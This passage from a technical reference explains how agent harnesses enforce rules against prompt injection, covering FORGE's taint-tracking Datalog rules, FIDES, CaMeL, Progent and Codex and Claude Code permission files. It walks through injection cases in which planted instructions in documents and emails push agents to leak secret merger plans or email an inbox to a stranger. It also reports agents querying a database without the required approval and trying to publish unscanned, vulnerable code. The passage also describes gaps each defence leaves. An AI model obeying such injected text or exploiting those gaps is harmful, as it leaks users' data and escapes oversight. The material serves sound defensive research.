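deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The taint label marks an event that an untrusted source may have influenced. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so taint spreads through a chain of dependencies of any length. The label for secrets spreads in the same way. The last rule denies any message that has both labels and is addressed to an outsider.

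In the example, a user asks an agent to summarise an outside company's document and email her the summary. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to a stranger. Bold marks the event where each label starts.

| Event | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the summary | no | no |
| The agent asks to read the document | no | no |
| The document arrives, with the injected instruction | **yes** | no |
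| The agent asks to read a sensitive internal file | yes | no |
| The file's contents arrive | yes | **yes** |
| The agent proposes an email to an outside address | yes | yes |

FORGE denies the email because it has both labels. The order in which the agent read the document and the internal file doesn't matter, because the model received both texts before writing the email. The rules would not deny the email if the agent had read only one of them. An agent that had read only the internal file could therefore still send it to an outsider by mistake, so the shop would also need rules about recipients.

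### The check before each action

When the model proposes an action, FORGE holds it and takes these steps:

1. It finds the message that proposed the action and waits until the graph includes everything that led up to it.
2. It collects facts about the action, the verified identity of whoever the agent is acting for, and the relevant part of the graph.
3. A Datalog engine derives everything that follows from these facts and the rules. This always finishes.
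4. A denial overrides a permission. If the rules produce neither, a default applies.
5. If the decision is a denial, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason.

The guarantee depends on complete mediation and an accurate graph. FORGE covers tool calls in the agent frameworks it supports, as well as web requests made through two common Python libraries, but not network connections that code opens in other ways.

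Palumbo and colleagues also used the graph in a rule that blocks a coding agent from publishing until a security scanner has passed every edit. Each scan has to come after the edit it covers. In one demonstration, the agent wrote a database query that was open to SQL injection and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt, and the agent ran the scanner, which found the fault. The agent then repaired the code, passed the scans and published it. A second rule blocks further edits once the unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines. Both rules depend on the scanner finding the faults.

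### How FORGE performed

In a study of information flow, an outside document contained instructions for an agent running GPT-4.1 mini to send secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the five trials in each of three set-ups, and it completed an ordinary task every time. The lack of leaks is largely due to the design, since FORGE's rules forbid this kind of email. Five trials are too few to measure how often FORGE wrongly blocks ordinary tasks. A policy that blocked the ordinary task 45% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of allowing it in all five trials.

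The AgentDojo test was larger. It used GPT-4o and one standard attack, with five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every row of the table, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. With the tool filter, a model chooses the permitted tools based on the user's request. The policy from Microsoft's FIDES system blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. FORGE's own policy checks where a call's arguments came from.

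| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy, enforced by FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FORGE's own policy stopped almost as many attacks as FIDES's, and the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under it. But the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than with prompting alone. The agent completed more tasks with the tool filter, which let through about 3% of attacks. That may be acceptable if a successful attack does little harm.

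Most of the remaining successes against FORGE's own policy were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes. Without them, the success rate is 0.2%. In the others, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its written answer, which FORGE doesn't check. GPT-4o is an old model, and the attack didn't adapt to the defence, so current agents and attackers might produce different figures.

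τ²-Bench includes no attacks on the agent, so it measures whether enforcement helps the agent follow business rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had the written rulebook both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The check typically took less than a millisecond.

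Enforcement can raise task success because a refusal identifies the rule the model broke, so the model can correct the call. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one of a model's calls, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other airline tasks, it stayed at 84.8%. The gain depended on the model. GPT-5.2's airline score rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

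These scores don't fully measure compliance, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

### When taint spreads too far

The low completion rate under FIDES's policy illustrates the main objection to taint tracking. Once an agent has read one untrusted item, the system treats every later action as untrusted, although most are harmless. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports tests in which FIDES flagged 94 of 140 cases where untrusted data had not influenced the later action. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases where untrusted data had influenced the agent's choice of action.

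One remedy is to check each argument instead of the agent's whole context, as FORGE's own policy does. If a tainted agent tries to send something, every destination must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. The agent can therefore read an untrusted web page and still email a colleague whom the user named. The policy allows a deletion only if the user asked for one, and it also checks the target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the file list and refuses any other. Such rules take work to write. The test policy had none for hotel prices or ratings, so in a few runs without the repeated prompt, the agent booked the hotel that the attacker wanted.

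In another remedy, the software stores untrusted text under a variable name and gives the main model only the name. If the task requires a summary, a separate model without tools reads the text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that this method reduces excess taint while keeping a deterministic guarantee. According to the survey, when a system can safely relax a label is still an open question.

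More detailed labels also help. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that list who may read each item. Suppose Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. Anything based on both emails gets the label

$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$

The agent therefore can't send the answer to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could answer him without asking. Alex gets an approval request only when information would reach somebody new.

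*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) replaces yes-or-no labels with probabilities and calculates how they combine along a graph like FORGE's. A policy could then tolerate a very small risk, but somebody would have to estimate the probabilities and choose a threshold.

FIDES's policy would block every refund at the shop, as SEAgent's rule would. The shop's existing limits can prevent much of the problem. If the agent can read only the current customer's data and reply only to that customer, a tainted reply can't reveal another customer's address, and the record check limits the refund regardless of the email's contents.

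### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on the programmer Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models. One model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program that sets out the possible tool calls in advance (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The other model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026) and checks these labels before each tool call. An injected instruction can distort a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

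FIDES lets the model plan as it works. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that each item has one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. The software combines the labels of everything the model has read, and each tool specifies which labels it accepts. For example, a file-writing tool can reject all calls once the model has read untrusted text.

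An agent with FIDES can therefore change its plan in response to what it reads, whereas CaMeL's program has to cover every case in advance. CaMeL suits a task that a trusted user has described. The shop's requests come from strangers, so its owner would have to write a trusted request herself, such as "find the order, identify the damaged item and refund its price".

CaMeL is still mainly a research design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticised CaMeL's restricted version of Python as hard to analyse and recommended a language built for security. *CaMeLoT* extends the design with ways to verify a plan before it runs.

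Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line agent also has experimental support for FIDES, but it doesn't cover all tools yet. In the Agent Framework, FIDES treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public by default, so if a developer forgot to label the tool that reads customers' emails, FIDES would trust the emails. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter.

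### Several agents, several sessions and people

Labels protect information only while they stay attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that securing each agent with CaMeL doesn't secure a system in which agents call one another. Their extension keeps the labels attached when information passes between agents. It reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.0%, but agents completed fewer tasks.

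FORGE records messages between agents in the same graph as everything else. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system of five agents that research the effects of drugs. One agent had to obtain approval before it consulted a US government database, and approval from an earlier session didn't count. Without FORGE, the system accessed the database 40 times without approval in 15 trials. With FORGE, the system also made 40 attempts without approval, but FORGE blocked them all, and the agent then obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

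Information can also pass between sessions through an agent's saved files. Suppose a customer falsely writes that the owner promised a €45 refund, and the shop's agent saves this in its case notes. If the harness doesn't save the taint label too, the next session may treat the claim as the shop's own record. Brewer and Nash anticipated a similar problem and attached the access history to the person rather than the program, because otherwise an analyst could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each.

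Palumbo and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that can serve several people and keeps one memory for all of them. Health details from a user's private conversation could come up when the user's manager asked about scheduling. The researchers split the agent into four agents with separate memories and had FORGE check what passed between them. In one example, FORGE rejected an answer that mentioned medical appointments and accepted a revised one that gave only the free and busy times. A language model judged the text, so a carefully worded detail could still get through.

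Labels can't follow information a person remembers. Brewer and Nash acknowledged that a computer can consider only what a user has accessed on it. If the shop's owner reads a supplier's confidential price in one session and types it into another, the gate treats it as her own trusted instruction. Within a single conversation, FORGE records each user message as depending on the latest message the user could see, so the labels carry over. That doesn't help if she mentions the price on the phone, so she and her staff have to know which information they may not pass on.

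## Writing rules and keeping them current

The shop's owner now has rules for refunds, files, recipients and queries. Any of them can start producing wrong decisions even if nobody edits it, because its author wrote it for the tasks and tools they knew about, and those change.

### Why fixed rules grow brittle

The right permission depends on the task. Shi and colleagues give the example of `send_email`. An agent needs this tool when a user asks it to email Alice an update, but not when the user asks it to summarise unread emails. If the tool is allowed during the summary task, an instruction injected into one of those emails could lead the agent to send private data to a stranger. A fixed rule that either allows or blocks `send_email` is therefore wrong for one of the two requests.

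A tool's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule denying the whole web-fetching tool also blocked the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages Claude publishes on Anthropic's site, before version 2.1.268. It no longer does, so a user who updates keeps the same settings file but loses that protection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists changes in tool behaviour among the open problems. It suggests analysing a tool's code, keeping records of what it did, and comparing versions.

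Exceptions are common, and they accumulate. *ActPlane* (2026) translated 607 written policies for agents into rules, and 214 of them needed an "unless" clause. Suppose a Claude Code user blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` and then exempts a harmless sample file. The exemption works only if it comes after the rule it modifies in the same settings file, and it can't reopen a folder that another rule blocks completely. Anyone who adds a second exemption has to check all of this again.

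Finally, rule writers can't foresee every legitimate need. Suppose a supplier recalls a kettle, and the shop has to warn everyone who bought one. The owner's rule works as she intended when she wrote it, but it lets the agent email only the customer on the open order, so the gate blocks nearly all the warnings.

### One rule from request to expiry

Suppose the delivery company updates the shop's label script, so that `make-label cancel A-20417` now cancels a label and reclaims the postage. The owner's Codex rule accepts anything after `make-label`, so it already permits the new command. The agent then cancels the label on a parcel the courier has just collected, and the parcel goes missing. Jonas, who packs the parcels, asks for a rule that makes the agent check with him first.

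The request should record the incident so that whoever reviews the rule later knows why it exists. Someone also has to be responsible for the rule, and Jonas is a good choice because he knows when parcels leave.

Codex lets him put test cases inside the rule:

```python
# Jonas, after a lost parcel. Review by 1 March 2027.
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["make-label", "cancel"],
    decision = "prompt",
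    justification = "The courier may already have the parcel",
    match = ["make-label cancel A-20417"],
    not_match = [
        "make-label A-20417",
        "make-label --quiet cancel A-20417",
    ],
)
```

`match` lists commands that the rule should cover, and `not_match` lists commands that it shouldn't. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, which helps catch a mistyped pattern before the rule takes effect. The last example shows a gap. If an option comes before `cancel`, the new rule doesn't match and the older rule lets the command run. The shop's developer can close the gap by making the script reject options in that position.

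The examples test one rule at a time. To find out what all the rules decide together, Jonas can use Codex's checking command:

```shell
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  --rules draft.rules \
  -- make-label cancel A-20417
```

OpenAI says the output contains the strictest decision and every matching rule. Here the old "allow" rule and the new "prompt" rule both match, so the decision is "prompt".

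Test cases can be too weak to catch a wrong rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security system for agents' tools, recommends several kinds of test. A coverage test checks that at least one case triggers each rule. In a mutation test, somebody deliberately breaks a rule, for example by changing a €100 limit to €1,000. If every case still passes, the cases don't test the limit. It also helps if someone other than the rule's author writes some of the cases, because an author who has misunderstood the policy will probably make the same mistake in the rule and its tests.

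The next stage is a trial in log-only mode, where the gate records what the new rule would decide but still enforces the old rules. Codex's documented rule decisions don't include a log-only setting, but Jonas can imitate one by running a month of recorded commands through the checking command to see how often the agent would have interrupted him. Unlike the learning modes of SELinux and AppArmor, this trial doesn't turn the log into rules.

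A short trial can't rule out wrongful refusals. Suppose a log contains 30 legitimate calls and a new rule would have refused none of them. The true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 9.5%, since

$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$

The old risk remains during a trial. That is harmless when the new rule is a permission, because a person still reviews the calls in the meantime. Jonas's rule is a restriction that follows a real loss and only adds a request for approval, so he should replay the old commands against it and then enforce it the same day.

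To enforce the rule, he adds it to the rules file and restarts Codex, which reads rules files at startup. Codex may show the justification in its approval prompts, so the person responding can see why approval is needed.

Teams should review each rule on a fixed date and whenever the tool changes or the rule blocks a legitimate action. Each review should include checking whether each permission is still necessary. The with-and-without comparison in *Aletheia* automates this check for rule files in code repositories. In a test set, it flagged all 314 rules that contained attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

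Ordinary programs are better than language models at finding rules that can never apply. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted structural faults in sets of rules. Programs running fixed checks found every fault. With 64 rules, language models reviewing the same kind of logic, written as code or prompts, found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten cases.

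When several controls overlap, a reviewer should also check which one provides the protection. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a Claude Code settings file intended to block all web access. The file allows every shell command except three, which it denies by name, and it also denies the two built-in web tools. Other programs can still connect to the web, so the protection depends mainly on the sandbox, which the file also turns on. Someone who later turned off the sandbox to fix an unrelated problem might assume that the deny rules were enough.

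Expiry dates suit permissions, because once a permission lapses, a person has to approve the call again. A restriction shouldn't lapse automatically, because that can let the agent act without approval. If Jonas's rule lapsed in March, the older rule would again let the agent cancel any label without asking. A restriction should have a date by which somebody must decide whether to keep it, and should stay in force until they do. Codex's documented rule fields don't include a responsible person or a date, so the shop has to record both in a comment and put the date in a calendar. Jonas can delete the rule once the developer moves cancellation into a separate script that no allow rule covers.

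### Saved approvals

Many rules skip these stages because they begin as a user's answer to a prompt. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can tell it to stop asking about `npm test *`, which covers the command with any arguments. Claude Code then saves an allow rule in the project's local settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that project. For a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Permission to edit files, by contrast, ends with the session.

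Claude Code offers to save a rule only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Its `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it comes from, which makes review easier.

When a user adds a command to the allowlist from a prompt, Codex writes a rule to `default.rules` in the user's settings folder, so an approval given in one project can apply in others. Codex may also suggest the rule's prefix, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully. If a user accepted the prefix `make-label` and the script was later changed so that it could also cancel labels, the user would have approved cancellations without knowing it.

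Rules saved this way have no recorded reason, no test cases and no review date. The shop's owner should read through them every month or so and delete any that nobody can explain. If she deletes one that the agent needs, the usual result is another prompt.

A harness can also save narrower approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, which reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments. In a study, 16 participants chose "always allow" within such limits 3.5 times as often as they did for a whole tool in an ordinary interface. ConLeash permitted 41.9% of calls by reusing an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. The study was small, and frequent reuse helps only if the limits are right.

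*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly suggests reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), by contrast, a user's confirmation works only once, for one exact call, and only if the records involved haven't changed since. For the shop, reuse suits `make-label`, where a mistake wastes some postage, and single-use confirmation suits large refunds.

People who write standing rules in advance don't necessarily get better protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model referred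 to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Approve everything | Model refers some actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an excess action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved most of the excess actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, they had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

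The last row of the table exaggerates the difference, because people who had chosen "never" got no prompts for those actions. But the group also blocked fewer excess actions overall, so this can't fully explain the difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything was statistically reliable. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will consider each one more carefully.

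### A policy for each task

Progent, which Shi and colleagues released in April 2025 and have since revised, addresses the first cause of brittleness by giving each task its own rules. A language model writes those rules, and ordinary code enforces them.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool under conditions on its arguments. Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. By default, the agent then receives the reason for the block and a request to try other tools or arguments.

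The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. As the agent works, it learns things that may require a different policy. After each tool call, a model decides whether an update might be necessary, without seeing the tool's result. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides that an update might be necessary.

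Ordinary code then compares the two policies. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A change from $P$ to $P'$ is a narrowing if

$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$

and otherwise an expansion. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but an expansion needs approval. To test the condition, a solver takes each tool in turn. If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the formulas for the arguments that the old and new policies allow, it looks for arguments $v$ that satisfy

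$\phi'(v) \land \lnot \phi(v)$

Any solution is a call that only the new policy would allow. If no tool has a solution, the change narrows the policy. Replacing one permitted recipient with another therefore counts as an expansion, even though the number of permitted recipients stays the same.

In the to-do list example from the start of this reference, the user asks the agent to carry out a list that arrived by email. The policy develops as follows.

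| Step | Call the agent proposes | Policy in force | Origin of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the email with the list | $P_1$ allows only `search_emails`, with that sender and subject | Written from the user's request |
| 2 | Look up the user's Slack name | $P_2$ adds `get_slack_info`, `read_emails` and `send_slack_msg` | Expansion, after approval |
| 3 | Read the 20 latest emails | $P_3$ limits Slack messages to `alice`, the user's own account | Narrowing, automatic |
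| 4 | Email the inbox to a stranger | $P_4 = P_3$ | No new permission |
| 5 | Post the summary to `alice` | $P_5 = P_4$ | No change |

In the change from $P_1$ to $P_2$, any call to `read_emails` is a solution, so the change is an expansion. For the change from $P_2$ to $P_3$, the solver searches for a Slack message to `alice` that $P_2$ forbids. None exists because $P_2$ allows messages to anyone, so Progent applies the change.

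The injected instruction arrives with the emails in step 3. If the model that updates the policy ignores it, the instruction doesn't affect the policy. If the instruction misleads the model into adding `send_email`, the solver finds that the new policy allows a call $P_3$ didn't, so the change needs approval. Unless someone approves it, Progent blocks the email in step 4.

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It doesn't ensure that the first policy was right or that the approver makes good decisions.

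### How Progent performed

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model, both as the agent and to write the policies. They also approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing in these tests, and the low attack success rates came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote. On AgentDojo, the researchers also tried other ways of handling updates:

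| Handling of updates | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatically refusing every expansion gave a slightly lower rate than approving every one. The first policy alone provided most of the protection because many test requests clearly state what the user wants. The result for human review assumes a careful reviewer who would never, for example, let an agent send money to just anyone.

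Newer agents leave fewer attacks for Progent to prevent. On an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand, with knowledge of which tools to trust, reduced the attack success rate on ASB to 0%. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text of an agent's answers, or attacks that use only the calls a task needs, such as persuading the agent to prefer one seller's product.

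### The objection to model-written policies

Having a model write the policy seems to bring back the unreliability that rules outside the model are supposed to remove. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises existing systems because they usually produce their policies with an unvalidated model call, so nothing guarantees that the policies are correct. For the same reason, Palumbo and colleagues require somebody to finalise FORGE's policy before a run begins, so FORGE can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

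Yan's study also supports the objection. Yan built a proxy in which a model sorts tools into categories and fixed rules then apply to each category. The rules were deterministic, but their effect depended on the model's classification, which was unreliable. In a simulation where users had forbidden a category, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, its label for what the tool does varied between runs for five of them.

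Progent limits the damage in ways that Yan's proxy doesn't. The model writes the first policy without reading untrusted data, a person can read the policy before the agent acts, and later errors can't add a permission without approval. An organisation can also write general policies by hand, and a model-written policy can't permit anything the general policies forbid.

But two kinds of error remain. The first policy may be too broad, so the ordinary code that enforces it will consistently permit harmful calls. Or an update may remove a permission that the agent still needs. Progent treats every update that narrows the policy as safe, but misleading data could cause one that stops a job halfway.

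The objection is therefore right that the policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the task. But such a policy still has an advantage over having a model judge each call, because text that the agent reads later can't cause the enforcement code to make an exception. For a general assistant with a new task every hour, Progent is better than the realistic alternative, a fixed policy broad enough for every task. The shop's jobs rarely change, so its owner doesn't need a model to write new rules for each email.

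### From written policy to rules

Models can also translate a standing rulebook into executable rules before an agent starts work, which leaves time to check the result. Producing rules that run is now easy. In *ActPlane*, a team of agents translated all 607 policies in 34 minutes, and only two translations needed a second attempt to compile. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a model repaired a faulty draft on the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the error message only identified the missing symbol, and in all 10 when the message included instructions for fixing the error.

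A rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules, and recommends rigorous validation. If the shop's handbook says "refund damaged items unless the customer is at fault", a translator has to decide what counts as fault and who determines it, which the owner may never have done.

Palumbo and colleagues check a translation in two ways. Coverage means that at least one rule represents every requirement in the text. Faithfulness means that the text justifies every rule. Their software works as follows:

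1. It splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition.
2. It links every rule to a requirement and reports any requirement or rule without a link.
3. A model that can't see the original text describes each rule in plain language, and the software compares this description with the requirement.
4. It checks the rules' assumptions about the system, such as the names of fields, against recorded runs.
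5. It records what the agent does with no policy enforced. A model judges each proposed call by the written policy, and the rules have to reach the same decisions, unless a disagreement turns out to be the judge's mistake.

Suppose the shop's handbook allows refunds of "up to €100 per customer per month", but the translated rule checks only whether a single refund exceeds €100. The description in step 3 would be "each refund may be up to €100", which shows that the monthly limit is missing. The link in step 2 wouldn't reveal this, because the requirement does have a rule.

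Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's policy five times and tested each translation five times on each of three tasks that they hadn't used to build it. A policy written by hand and two of the translations succeeded in all 15 trials. The other three translations succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline allows a cancellation if the ticket is business class ($B$), the airline cancelled the flight ($C$), the customer booked within the last 24 hours ($H$), or the customer has insurance ($I$) and a reason that it covers ($R$). The correct condition is

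$B \lor C \lor H \lor (I \land R)$

The main fault in the translations was to require a covered reason for every cancellation, in effect

$R \land (B \lor C \lor H \lor I)$

All five translations agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. But the recorded runs contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge labelled all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed too. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so the comparison couldn't reveal an error they shared.

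The same thing can happen with rules that people write. If the shop's owner tests a new refund rule only on last year's fraudulent claims, a rule that blocks all refunds will get a perfect score. Her test cases also need to include every kind of refund the policy allows, even if she has to invent examples of kinds missing from the log.
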